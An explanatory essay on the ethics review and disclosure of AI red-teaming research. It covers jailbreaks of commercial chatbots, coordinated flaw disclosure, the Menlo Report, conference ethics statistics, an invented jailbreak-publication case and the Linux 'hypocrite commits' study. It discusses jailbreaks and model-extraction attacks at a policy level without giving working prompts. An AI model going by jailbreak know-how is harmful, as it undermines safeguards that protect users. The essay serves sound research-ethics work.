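# Who should review the ethics of AI red-teaming research before it is published

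## What a reviewer of AI red-teaming research has to decide

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system, with or without its maker's permission, to find its failures. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines it as a structured testing effort that covers both unforeseen behaviour and the risk that people will misuse the system. Much of this work now targets language models, the systems behind chatbots, and much of it looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its maker trained it to refuse. Researchers publish their findings so that companies can repair their systems and everyone else can judge how far to trust them, but attackers can read the same papers. A reviewer has to decide whether the researchers behaved ethically and how much of their work should become public. The reviewer could be the researchers themselves, their employer, a university board, a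 conference committee, or the company whose system they attacked.

The term "red-teaming" comes from the US military, which assigned some of its own people to play the enemy in war games. The colour refers to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, 2024). Computer security borrowed the term for teams that break into an organisation's systems to show what a real intruder could do. In AI the term is used more loosely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, most run by AI companies, and found no agreement on goals, on who should take part or on what to report afterwards. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) notes that "attack" sometimes means malicious conduct and sometimes only testing a model under unusual conditions.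 A reviewer therefore learns little about a paper's risks from its label, because work presented as an attack may endanger nobody and a routine-sounding evaluation may contain working jailbreaks.

### Who publishes this research

Academic researchers mostly attack models from outside. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, point out that most of these researchers have no mandate from the organisations whose models they probe, and compare much of the field to "gray hat" hackers, who break in without permission but mean well. AI companies run their own teams and bring in outsiders. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and Anthropic once asked several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make its chatbot misbehave, according to Gillespie and colleagues. Security firms sell testing to companies that have no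 team, and publishing a jailbreak under the firm's name also advertises its services. Independent evaluators work for developers and governments. FAR.AI, for example, tests models for OpenAI before release and for the EU AI Office afterwards, according to *Adam Gleave*, AI Frontiers' profile of its founder.

Hobbyists also red-team AI systems. More than 2,000 volunteers, a few of them children, tried to break chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, and online communities trade jailbreaks all year. An employee may have signed a non-disclosure agreement that rules out any public warning, while a hobbyist has usually agreed only to a chatbot's terms of service.

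### Conduct and publication

A reviewer has to decide separately whether the researchers did the work ethically and what they should publish, because the way they ran an experiment doesn't determine whether someone could misuse the paper.

Much of a reviewer's judgement of the researchers' conduct depends on whose machines they used. Lent and colleagues describe a custom among security researchers, who expect to obtain consent before testing a service that runs on someone else's infrastructure, but not before testing software on their own computers, even where the licence forbids it. By that custom, testing a model that anyone can download raises fewer questions than testing a commercial chatbot with millions of users. Some attacks can also expose people by recovering private information from a model's training data. One team avoided this by planting invented records in the data and then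 trying to recover those. Studies of fraud or persuasion may require researchers to deceive people who have not agreed to take part. The testers themselves can also be at risk, because they may spend their days getting a model to produce violent, hateful or sexual material. Gillespie and colleagues compare them to social media content moderators, whose psychological injuries went unexamined for years.

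Refusing permission also has drawbacks. Lent and colleagues discuss a thought experiment by Kohno and colleagues in which someone leaks the user data of an AI hiring tool. Studying the data might prove that the tool discriminates, but would violate the privacy of the people in it. A reviewer who looks mainly at consequences may approve the study, while one who starts from individual rights may refuse it, without either making a mistake in reasoning.

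A reviewer usually has to decide how much of the research should be published. Researchers can report a finding without the method, or the method without working examples. They can also withhold their code or the names of the affected products. Teams differ widely in what they release. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, only three led to the release of specific examples of harmful behaviour. One of those three came with a dataset of 38,961 attacks, while other teams did not publish their findings on national security.

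Two papers from 2026 show how close these decisions can be. *ADVERSA*, a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, withheld the prompts that had worked and the descriptions of two test objectives, but offered more detail to researchers on request. Its author did not notify the three companies before publication, reasoning that the general approach was already well known. *Blind Compliance*, which links jailbreaking to research on coercive control, reproduced the text of a jailbreak because its authors saw no way to make their argument without it. They also named the jailbreak's creator, who publicly takes credit for it. They reasoned that the jailbreak already circulated freely among enthusiasts, so the paper would help defenders more than it would spread the technique.

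Both papers thus rely on the claim that the dangerous part was already public. That may well be true in each case, but an outsider could check it, and "public" can mean anything from a post on a hobbyist forum to a paper that explains why the post works. In *ADVERSA*, the author also decides who counts as a genuine safety researcher and may see more.

Withholding code is not always the cautious choice. Lent and colleagues found no usable code for 36% of the 80 papers they surveyed, and they regard this as a failing because attackers will find time to rebuild a method, while overworked defenders may not. They also cite evidence for more caution from software, where attackers exploited more than half of the most widely abused flaws within a day of disclosure. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, compares the problem to biology, where scientists have long argued over whether some methods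 are too hazardous to publish.

### Why the habits of software security fit AI badly

Software security's standard answer to this dilemma is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw privately tells those who can fix it and gives them time to do so before telling the public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) recounts that the practice is about 30 years old and that governments in the United States and Europe now require it of many organisations. People still disagree about when to release a report, how much detail to include and who should receive it, according to CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that brokers such reports.

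Telling companies about a flaw before publishing it can work for AI. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes a way to extract hidden details of commercial models. The researchers worked with the makers of all the affected products until mitigations were in place, and sent advance copies of the paper to other companies that might have the same weakness. Another group found the flaw independently at about the same time, which supports the researchers' view that keeping it secret would not have protected anyone for long.

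Unlike that flaw, many jailbreaks have no remedy and no list of owners. Models share methods and components, so a weakness in one may recur in dozens of products, yet people who report flaws often tell only one company, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains. FAR.AI has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, in models from every leading developer. A researcher who notifies one company and then publishes may leave its competitors' users exposed. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, announced FLARE-AI, a system that sends one report to everyone concerned, though only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when it launched in July 2026.

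There may also be no complete fix. A software company can often correct a few lines of code, but the maker of a model may have to retrain it, at great expense, and may still not remove the problem. Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days' notice before publication, though such a deadline makes most sense if a repair is likely within that time. If no repair is coming, a reviewer has to ask what the delay would achieve. It sometimes gives the company time to add a filter or warn its customers, but it can also achieve very little.

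It can be unclear whether a report describes a flaw. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so one missed message is almost no evidence of a problem, but a reliable way to get past the filter would be a flaw. Cattell and colleagues use this example to show that reports about AI often need statistical evidence. They add that companies change their models without any sign that users can see, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce last month's result.

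The last difficulty is that proof of a flaw can be as dangerous as the flaw itself. To show that a model will give instructions for a weapon, a researcher has to obtain the instructions. Some outputs are illegal to possess whatever the researcher's purpose, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 reporting systems, identifies guidance on such cases as a recurring problem. A jailbreak can also have serious consequences for the company. Rich Barton-Cooper wrote in AI Frontiers in August 2026 (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*) that an alleged jailbreak limited to cyberattacks had led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

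### The candidates

Self-assessment is probably the most common arrangement. The authors or their employer review the ethics of the work, and no outside party can object. These reviewers know the research better than anyone, but they also have the least reason to stop it.

An institutional board is the standing research ethics board of a university or company, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. Under US law, its review applies to human-subjects research, meaning research on living people or their identifiable data, so a study that attacks only a model may fall outside its remit.

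A conference ethics committee examines submitted papers that the conference's reviewers have flagged. It sees the work once the experiment is over.

The company whose system was attacked knows that system and can fix it. It usually uses a bug bounty, a programme in which it permits and pays for reports of flaws under terms it writes.

Less common candidates include outside evaluators who work within AI companies, and boards that examine a project before it begins. These reviewers could all apply the same standard, such as the four Menlo principles of 2012 for ethics in computing research, and still reach different verdicts, because they differ in what they want, know and see.

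### Five questions to ask of a reviewer

Reviewers differ in five ways: whether they are independent of both the author and the target, whether they understand the work, whether they act before the harm occurs, whether they can stop anything, and which work never reaches them.

Independence mostly means having no conflict of interest, that is, nothing to gain or lose by the verdict. The author and the company whose system was attacked both have a conflict. Publication brings the author a reputation and perhaps customers, while silence spares the company embarrassment and expense. CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* describes people who find flaws and get more press coverage than the flaws' severity warrants, and companies that threaten legal action to suppress a report. Each side tends to call the other irresponsible, the company because the finder published before a fix existed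 and the finder because the fix took so long. CERT/CC avoids the older phrase "responsible disclosure" for this reason.

An author benefits if the flaw looks serious and its publication looks harmless, while a company benefits if the flaw looks minor and its publication looks reckless. Either pair of claims could be true, but a reviewer should be suspicious of both, since a flaw too minor to fix is unlikely to be too dangerous to describe. Reviewers at a neutral institution can also have conflicts of interest. Kohno and colleagues imagine an industry researcher who, while reviewing an anonymous manuscript, learns of a severe flaw in their employer's software. Warning the employer would protect users but betray the authors' confidence.

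People who know nothing about red-teaming can easily be independent, so a reviewer's competence has to be judged separately. General checklists do not make up for a lack of expertise. One checklist for language research includes the question of whether a project's products could be used to harm or manipulate people. Lent and colleagues observe that for attack research the answer is typically yes, so reviewers cannot use the question to distinguish a dangerous paper from an ordinary one. Technical skill is not enough either, because a specialist who can reproduce a jailbreak may have no training in law or in the treatment of distressed testers. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes between companies and the people who report flaws. Such a panel would help with independence and, if its members were well chosen, with competence.

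The timing of review matters because the harms occur at different times. An experiment on a live service or on unsuspecting people does its damage while it runs, so a reviewer who first sees it in a manuscript can only censure it. The harm from publication begins when anyone can read the paper. Many researchers post their papers publicly before any conference has accepted them, and by then it is too late for a committee to ask for cuts.

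Reviewers' powers vary just as much. An institutional board can refuse permission for an experiment within its remit. A conference can reject a paper but cannot withdraw a copy already online. The company can repair its product, close the researcher's account or threaten to sue, but none of these actions is a judgement on the ethics of the work. Only the authors can stop both the experiment and its publication.

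The question about missing work is the easiest to forget, because a reviewer's own records won't show it. Of the 80 peer-reviewed papers that Lent and colleagues surveyed, 41 contained no discussion of ethics and none reported coordinated disclosure. Part of the explanation is innocent, since many of the papers attacked old models or ones the researchers had trained themselves. But researchers who want to notify a company may find no one to tell. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Jailbreaks were in scope at a rate of 27%, compared with 90% for model extraction, the theft of a model's internal details.

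University review can also miss this work, because an attack on a commercial model that uses no personal data may not need ethics approval, however dangerous the result. By contrast, Lent and colleagues obtained approval from Aalborg University's ethics committee for a survey in which they read published papers and recorded facts about their authors.

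## The Menlo Report of 2012 and what it asks of reviewers

The Menlo principles came out of arguments about botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Researchers could learn a lot about a botnet by getting inside it, and by 2009 several teams had done so. That January, a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara took over a botnet called Torpig for ten days. The infected machines sent the team 70 gigabytes of stolen data, including login details for 8,310 accounts at banks and other businesses. The researchers argued that they had kept harm to the victims low and gathered enough information to warn them. They passed the data to internet providers, law enforcement and the US Department of Defense.

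Two months later the BBC programme *Click* paid to use a botnet, made it send thousands of spam messages to the BBC's own test accounts, and then disabled the malicious software on strangers' computers. A law firm said this probably broke the UK's Computer Misuse Act, and the BBC replied that it had acted in the public interest. Researchers at the University of Washington, by contrast, had given up part of their work on botnets because they could not rule out that the infected machines in their laboratory would attack somebody else's. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013) describes all three cases and concludes that the field had no clear standard for judging such work.

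### From Belmont to Menlo

Their document is the official companion to *The Menlo Report* (2012), which tried to supply that standard. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for both. A working group of 15 people met over 16 months, and the report is named after the city where many of the meetings took place. The lead authors were David Dittrich of the University of Washington, who had run experiments on a live botnet, and Erin Kenneally of the University of California, San Diego. Other members came from universities, research institutes, the department and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, but none came from a large software company.

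The Menlo Report is modeled on medicine's Belmont Report. A US national commission wrote the Belmont Report in 1979, after the public learned that doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had for decades left Black men with syphilis untreated to watch the disease progress. The Belmont principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice underlie the federal rules that require institutional boards to review research on people.

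The Menlo group kept all three principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. The federal rules protect research subjects, but an attack on a computer may have none, so the group also wanted reviewers to look for any potential to harm humans, whether or not they were taking part in the research. A security researcher can affect millions of machines within seconds and never learn who was using them, whereas a medical researcher who draws blood meets each subject and can stop when something goes wrong. The same reasoning applies to AI red-teaming, since a published jailbreak can hurt people even if the study behind it had no human subjects.

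### What each principle requires

The Menlo Report asks researchers to begin with a stakeholder analysis, a list of everyone a study or its publication may affect. Bailey and colleagues include criminals because they will read the results and may act on them before anyone else does.

Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. Researchers usually meet this principle through informed consent. They explain the project and its risks, and people are free to refuse or to leave. The Menlo Report extends the principle to people whom the research affects only through their computers. Sometimes researchers cannot get consent, as when a study involves several hundred thousand infected machines whose owners cannot be asked. In other studies, asking would change the result, because people who know that a fake scam is coming will not react as they normally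 would. A US review board may then waive consent, but only if the risk is minimal, the subjects' rights and welfare do not suffer, the study would be impracticable without the waiver and, where appropriate, the researchers tell the subjects afterwards. An anonymous researcher ignored all these requirements in the "Internet Census 2012", using hundreds of thousands of strangers' devices to scan the entire internet and then publishing the data.

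Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing probable benefits and minimizing probable harms. It does not require zero risk, which the group warned would stop useful research. The group suggested comparing a danger with those users already face in ordinary life, such as crashes and viruses. In 2008 a team found that it could use radio to read private data from an implanted heart defibrillator and change the treatment the device gave. They published the finding without the specifics of the attack, and explained in the paper why they thought safer devices in future justified the risk. Beneficence also obliges researchers to plan for accidents by deciding beforehand whom they will notify and what would make them stop.

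Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who receives the benefits. In medicine it mostly governs the choice of subjects, but in security it also governs when to publish, because attackers may exploit a newly published flaw faster than anyone can repair it, harming users. The Companion gives a good example and a bad one. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a practical attack on the system that directs computers to websites. The vulnerable software served between 40% and 70% of internet users. He arranged repairs before announcing anything, and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly in the meantime. The following year an anonymous researcher spent about two weeks trying to explain several dozen flaws to LxLabs, an Indian maker of web-hosting software, then gave up and published them all with instructions. Within days attackers had struck several sites that used the software,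 and one British hosting company lost more than 100,000 accounts.

Respect for law and public interest requires researchers to find out which laws and contracts apply, to be open about their methods and results, and to answer for what they do. The group made it a separate principle partly because computer laws differ so much between countries. In July 2009, a Vietnamese security centre helping South Korea trace an attack took control of two servers in Britain. The centre cited a Vietnamese decree that permits urgent action before reporting, and the public dispute that followed eventually involved the Vietnamese government. Where laws conflict with one another or with the public interest, the group expected researchers who disobey a law to have an ethical justification and to accept the consequences.

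### Who applies the principles

*The Menlo Report* "does not recommend particular enforcement mechanisms". The group wrote mainly for researchers, professional societies, publication committees and funders, and secondarily for ethics boards. It argued that computing research would benefit from the kind of oversight that boards already gave to medicine, and that researchers whose work fell outside the boards' remit should regulate themselves by community standards.

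The group also worried that the boards might wrongly exempt a dangerous study or rush it through, because few had members who understood computing. It therefore made researchers responsible for pointing out the risks of their own work, so the arrangement depends most on the people who gain most from publication. This is hard to reconcile with the view, in a passage that Bailey and colleagues quote with approval, that ethics boards exist because researchers have conflicts of interest and "cannot always be trusted to conduct research ethically without oversight".

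Bailey and colleagues came closest to an alternative when they described the biosafety committees that oversee work on viruses and recombinant DNA in the United States. These committees have more specialists than an ordinary ethics board, review projects more often, examine the lead scientist's expertise more closely and match the precautions to the danger. The Companion raises the possibility of similar committees for the riskiest computing research, but contains no design for them. A reviewer can learn from the two documents what to examine, but much less about who should be independent of whom or who can halt a project. A company that funds its own AI red-teaming can follow every recommendation without showing its work to an outsider.

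### How security researchers have used it

Security conferences were slow to recognize the report. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's four leading conferences, has encouraged authors to read it since its 2022 call for papers, which followed a scandal over an experiment on the Linux operating system. By 2024, three of the four conferences referred to it, including USENIX Security. According to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), the Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without replacing it. The report never had legal force, but it is the field's usual reference, and it was archived just as AI was raising new cases.

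Sri Ramulu and colleagues also examined all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, recording whether each discussed ethics and looking for considerations that matched the Menlo principles. All three coders read the first 30 papers. Two of them then coded independently up to the 460th, and all three met after every 30 papers to settle doubtful cases. After that, only one person coded each paper, and the lead author checked a random tenth of the total.

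Of the 1,154 papers, 839 (72.7%) did not discuss ethics, 270 (23.4%) had a separate section on it and 45 (3.9%) discussed it elsewhere. Only 36 papers (3.1%) mentioned the Menlo Report by name, though the coders found content matching at least one of its principles in 251 (21.8%).

| Principle | What the coders looked for | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Informed consent | 89 | 7.7% |
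| Respect for persons | Protection of vulnerable groups | 11 | 1.0% |
| Beneficence | Balancing of harms and benefits | 159 | 13.8% |
| Beneficence | Confidentiality | 110 | 9.5% |
| Justice | Payment of participants | 79 | 6.8% |
| Justice | Fairness and equity | 18 | 1.6% |
| Law and public interest | Compliance with laws | 56 | 4.9% |

Most of the 72.7% of papers that did not discuss ethics offered proofs, system designs or detection methods, and reported neither experiments on people nor a specific flaw, so the figure is not a failure rate. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (21%) of the other 1,038. Papers were thus about four times as likely to discuss ethics if they involved the kind of research that institutional boards review, and much AI red-teaming falls outside that area. Detailed instructions to authors may not change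 this much. The ACM's conference, CCS, gave minimal guidance in 2024 and the NDSS symposium gave a good deal, yet 79% of the papers at each did not discuss ethics.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues say in their summary that the weighing of harms against benefits is lacking, but in their results they report it as the most common ethical topic. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because about half of the papers that discussed ethics did some weighing, while six in seven of all papers did none. Even a bare statement that the research harmed nobody could count as weighing. A reader would usually not find out why the researchers thought the benefits of their work outweighed its dangers.

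The same team interviewed 24 security researchers, many of whom also review papers, for an average of 48 minutes each. All had agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most. They tended to define ethical research as a balance of harm and benefit, but had no common method for weighing the two, and often relied on instinct or on what their advisers had taught them. Several had dropped projects because they could find no ethical way to do them, and a count of published papers would miss those projects. One reviewer said that a committee can't tell whether research was ethical, only whether the authors "address the ethics issues in their write-up". Another would immediately reject any paper with serious ethical problems, while others would publish some such papers as a lesson. An interviewee who knew both academia and industry thought academics were too cautious and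 industry was "dramatically under-cautious".

### An invented example

Suppose a security firm sends 20,000 queries to 10 commercial chatbots through ordinary customer accounts, pays raters to mark the harmful answers, and finds a jailbreak that works on 8 of the chatbots. The firm could publish everything at once, including the prompts that worked. It could publish the success rate and a general description without the prompts. Or it could tell the chatbots' makers privately and publish everything after 90 days.

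Respect for persons applies most directly to the raters. The firm should have told them what kind of material they would read and let them stop without penalty. If it did not, no decision about publication can correct that. The principle also covers the people who use the eight chatbots. They have some claim to know that the safeguards they rely on fail, which favours publishing at least the success rate and the products' names immediately rather than after 90 days.

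Whether publication satisfies beneficence depends partly on whether attackers can use the prompts before developers block them. Suppose attackers can use them within a day of publication, the makers of five chatbots need 30 days to block them, and the makers of three others never manage it. Full publication exposes the five for about a month and the three indefinitely. Delaying publication until the five are fixed protects them but only postpones the harm from the other three. Partial publication is the safest choice in this case, although it also prevents outsiders from testing whether the five repairs work.

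The principle of justice applies here because the firm has shared the benefits and burdens unevenly. It gets the publicity, while the raters did the unpleasant work and the users bear the risk. Delayed publication is fair only if the firm notifies all eight makers, including small ones that have no address for such reports. Partial publication is unfair if the firm privately shows the prompts to a few favoured customers, who can then protect themselves while everyone else waits.

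The fourth principle gives reasons both for and against full publication. Openness about methods favours it, because nobody can check the claim of 8 out of 10 without the prompts. But the firm may have broken the chatbots' terms of service with its 20,000 queries, and some of the outputs may be unlawful to distribute, so it would have to settle both questions before publishing.

A sensible reviewer might combine the options by asking the firm to release the success rates and the products' names now, send the prompts to all eight makers, and publish the prompts later if the repairs succeed. That is probably the best answer here, but it requires the reviewer to decide that preventing misuse matters more, for now, than letting others verify the result. *The Menlo Report* does not rank its principles in a way that would settle this.

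### Consequences and rights

Some of these conflicts go back to an old division in moral philosophy, which *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) explains for security researchers. Someone who reasons from consequences picks the option with the best balance of good and bad results, while someone who reasons from rights will not violate a duty owed to a person, even for a better balance. The Menlo principles contain both kinds of reasoning, since beneficence is mostly about consequences and informed consent is mostly about rights.

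Kohno and colleagues built scenarios in which consequentialist and rights-based ethics give opposite answers. In one, researchers discover a flaw in an implanted medical device whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody can repair the device, and Kohno and colleagues stipulate that nobody will ever exploit the flaw. If patients hear of it, some will live in fear, and others will have the device removed or refuse it and lose the ten years of life it would have given them. The researchers should keep quiet if they judge by consequences, but they should disclose the flaw if they judge by rights, because patients are entitled to make an informed choice about their own bodies, even if most would rather not have known.

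Reviewers can split the same way over the jailbreak. One who weighs consequences might forgive the firm for telling its raters too little if the study protected millions of users. One who starts from rights would object no matter how many users benefited. The two might well agree about the prompts, since publishing them endangers people who never accepted the risk.

Kohno and colleagues removed nearly all uncertainty from these scenarios and allowed only two options so that the approaches would diverge. The scenarios therefore don't show that reviewers mostly disagree about philosophy. In the simplest disclosure case, where a maker can fix a flaw if told about it, researchers would tell the maker before the public under both approaches. Much of the argument over the invented jailbreak is about facts, such as how quickly eight companies can respond, and reviewers could settle some of it by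 asking the companies.

Kohno and colleagues advise conference committees to discuss why members think a paper is ethically wrong, not only whether they think so, because members who reason differently may otherwise misunderstand each other. They ask researchers to list the harms, benefits and rights at stake for each stakeholder under each possible decision, both with and without an attacker. They also warn against choosing an outcome and then finding a theory to justify it, and encourage decision-makers to state any interest they have in the result.

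### Are the principles too abstract?

Critics can fairly say that the principles are too general to decide a case. Kohno and colleagues point out that anyone applying a set of principles to security has to make them concrete and add rules for which takes priority when they conflict. *The Menlo Report* has no such rules. Sri Ramulu and colleagues call it a good starting point that lacks actionable guidance, particularly on vulnerable people. They also cite McNamara and colleagues, who found that professional codes of ethics did not significantly affect the decisions of people in computing. And if beneficence can support either publishing or withholding the same prompts, depending on a guess about how long repairs will take, an author can easily reach the verdict they prefer and justify it in terms of the principles.

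The usual reply is that the principles give different reviewers a common checklist. Kohno and colleagues note that people can apply them without becoming ethicists, which matters for conference reviewers who are volunteers and engineers. The Companion's questions are also more specific than the principles. Bailey and colleagues ask, for example, who is likely to act on the information first, and how quickly attackers will exploit a flaw compared with how quickly others will repair it. The answers for Kaminsky's disclosure differ from those for the disclosure that harmed LxLabs's customers.

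The reply is partly persuasive. A checklist makes omissions visible, and without one a reviewer of the jailbreak paper might never think of the raters or of the smallest of the eight makers. It also lets an author, a university board and a conference committee see exactly where they disagree. But it works much less well when an interested party fills it in alone. The invented firm could answer all of the Companion's questions itself, assume that the makers will respond quickly, and publish the prompts the same afternoon, and nobody would have the authority under the report to object.

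## The Linux kernel study of 2020 and the limits of university boards

*The Menlo Report* left much of the ethical review of computing research to researchers, but a university board can also stop an experiment before it begins. In 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the people who maintain Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, without asking them or the university's board. The board considered the study only after a leading conference had accepted the paper, and then decided that it had no authority over the study.

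### How a US board works

The boards' authority comes from the Common Rule, a regulation that many US federal agencies share. It applies to human-subjects research that one of those agencies conducts, supports or regulates. Universities generally require review of other research on people too. A company that tests its own chatbot with its own money is usually outside the rule.

Whether a board has to review a study depends mainly on the definition of a human subject. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the version on the US health department's website, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through "intervention or interaction", or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses or generates. Interaction includes communication, so an email can count. But the information has to be about the person,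 so phoning a shop to ask its opening hours doesn't make the person who answers a human subject.

A board needs at least five members, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Human Subjects Brief History*. One must be a scientist, one a nonscientist, and one unaffiliated with the institution. Members may not judge projects in which they have a conflicting interest. No member is required to know anything about computers, though the board can invite outside specialists to advise it without voting.

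Most studies never reach a meeting of the board. Some research on people, including many surveys, is exempt from most of the rule because it falls into a listed category. Expedited review covers certain studies with no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life or a routine examination. One experienced member can approve such a study, but only the full board can reject it. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 67% of applications were exempt, 23% were expedited and 3% went to the full board, according to its *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Another 2% were not human-subjects research, so they didn't need the board's approval.

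Researchers often complain that boards are slow, and published figures support this complaint at some institutions. Indiana University publishes its own review times beside the 2022 medians from AAHRPP, which accredits research protection programmes. The table adds figures from UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report*.

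| Days from submission to decision | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAHRPP, median, 2022 | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| Indiana University, medians in three quarters | 9 to 13 | 17 to 22.5 | 14 to 39 |
| Mount Sinai, median, 2024 | not given | 62 | 59 |
| UCCS, average, fiscal 2024 | 10 (with expedited) | 10 (with exempt) | not given |

Mount Sinai is a medical school that reviews many studies that could injure patients, so its review times are probably a poor guide for computing studies. A computer scientist who only needs a board to confirm that a study is exempt can expect to wait about two weeks.

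### The experiment on the maintainers

Anyone can propose a change to Linux by emailing a patch, usually a short piece of code, to the maintainers, who check it before adding it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wanted to know whether a malicious contributor could get them to approve a patch that seemed to fix a minor bug but introduced a security flaw. They called such patches "hypocrite commits". In August 2020 they sent several from Gmail accounts under false names, without telling the maintainers that this was research.

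The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches, one of them valid. The conference counted five, including one that the researchers had accidentally sent from one of the same accounts. None of the three flawed patches entered Linux. The valid one did, but the maintainers later removed it because the researchers had sent it under a false identity.

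Wu and Lu (2020) described their precautions in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They kept each flawed patch under five lines. As soon as a maintainer approved one, they would point out the flaw, ask for the patch to go no further and supply a correct fix. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, gave a different account in his talk *Trust and the Linux development model* (2024). He said that maintainers had rejected one flawed patch at once and recognized that the other two were wrong, and that the paper had ignored this.

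The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy reviewed the paper that autumn. In a statement the following May, IEEE S&P (2021) said that all four reviewers had recommended it and that their scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. Because the reviewers agreed, the programme committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting.

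In November, Wu and Lu posted the abstract on Twitter, and several people objected that the study was research on human subjects. The conference's chairs asked them to take the question to their university's board. On 1 December, a group including the security specialists Linderud and Torres-Arias wrote to ask the conference to reconsider. They said that members of the kernel's core team seemed never to have heard of the study and that no public information identified the malicious patches. Wu and Lu maintain that they reported their findings to the Linux community before submitting the paper.

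The board reviewed a form that the researchers had filled in and determined that the study was not human-subjects research. The chairs and reviewers discussed the paper again and kept it in the programme because of that determination. Edge (2021) reported in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that the statement "IRB exempt was issued" appeared on Lu's home page. This was inaccurate, since exempt research involves human subjects and the board had found none. It also made the board's determination sound like approval.

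The dispute revived in April 2021, when another Minnesota researcher sent the maintainers some poor patches based on the output of a new tool. The university says that he sent them in good faith. Kroah-Hartman thought they were part of the same experiment, and on 20 April he said that maintainers should by default reject anything from the university's addresses. He also prepared to undo 190 earlier Minnesota patches and set aside 68 more for manual review. The next day the heads of the computer science department said in *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (Heimdahl and Terveen, 2021) that they had just learned the details and had suspended the research.

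On 23 April the Linux Foundation, which supports the system's development, asked the university to identify every deliberately flawed patch and withdraw the paper. It also wanted future board reviews to "normally ensure the consent of those being experimented on", according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. The authors withdrew the paper on 26 April, before the programme committee's planned vote on retracting it. In their letter to the chairs, Wu and Lu (2021) said they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others copy it.

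By then the maintainers had begun to re-examine 435 Minnesota patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. They found that 349 were correct and 39 needed new fixes. One commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the final report included thanks to 85 developers for this work. The experiment had taken up a few maintainers' time, so most of the harm came from the loss of trust. The university had promised ethics training for its staff, but according to Kroah-Hartman, it admitted in February 2022 that the training had never taken place.

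### Where the review failed

The most obvious failure was the timing. The researchers ran the experiment in August and consulted the board only after the conference had accepted the paper, when the board could no longer protect the maintainers. IEEE S&P later said it had been wrong to ask them to consult the board at that stage, because researchers should get a determination before they begin. Wu and Lu explained that they had not thought of the work as human research, and concluded that researchers should not trust their own judgment on the question. But the system depends on that judgment, because a board usually learns of a study only if the researchers think they need to ask.

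Even if the researchers had submitted the same form earlier, in July, they would probably have received the same answer and could have gone ahead with the board's letter.

The board's answer depended on the legal definition of human-subjects research. Wu and Lu argued that they were studying how Linux handles patches, not how individuals behave, and that they had collected no personal information. On this view the maintainers were like the employee who gives out the shop's opening hours. But the experiment tested whether a particular person would notice a flaw, and that person's reply was the result. One of the researchers who first complained wrote in the comments on LWN that it was plainly intentional research on human subjects, and deceptive. That is the more natural reading of the definition, though the wording also allows Wu and Lu's. The programme committee debated the point at length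 without agreeing, and the university never changed its position.

A board that accepted jurisdiction might still have approved the study. Maintainers routinely read five-line patches, so the risk to each of them was arguably minimal, and a board can waive consent for minimal-risk research under the conditions described earlier. The board would probably have required the researchers to explain the deception afterwards. The greater danger was that a flawed patch would reach Linux users, who were not research subjects under any reading of the definition.

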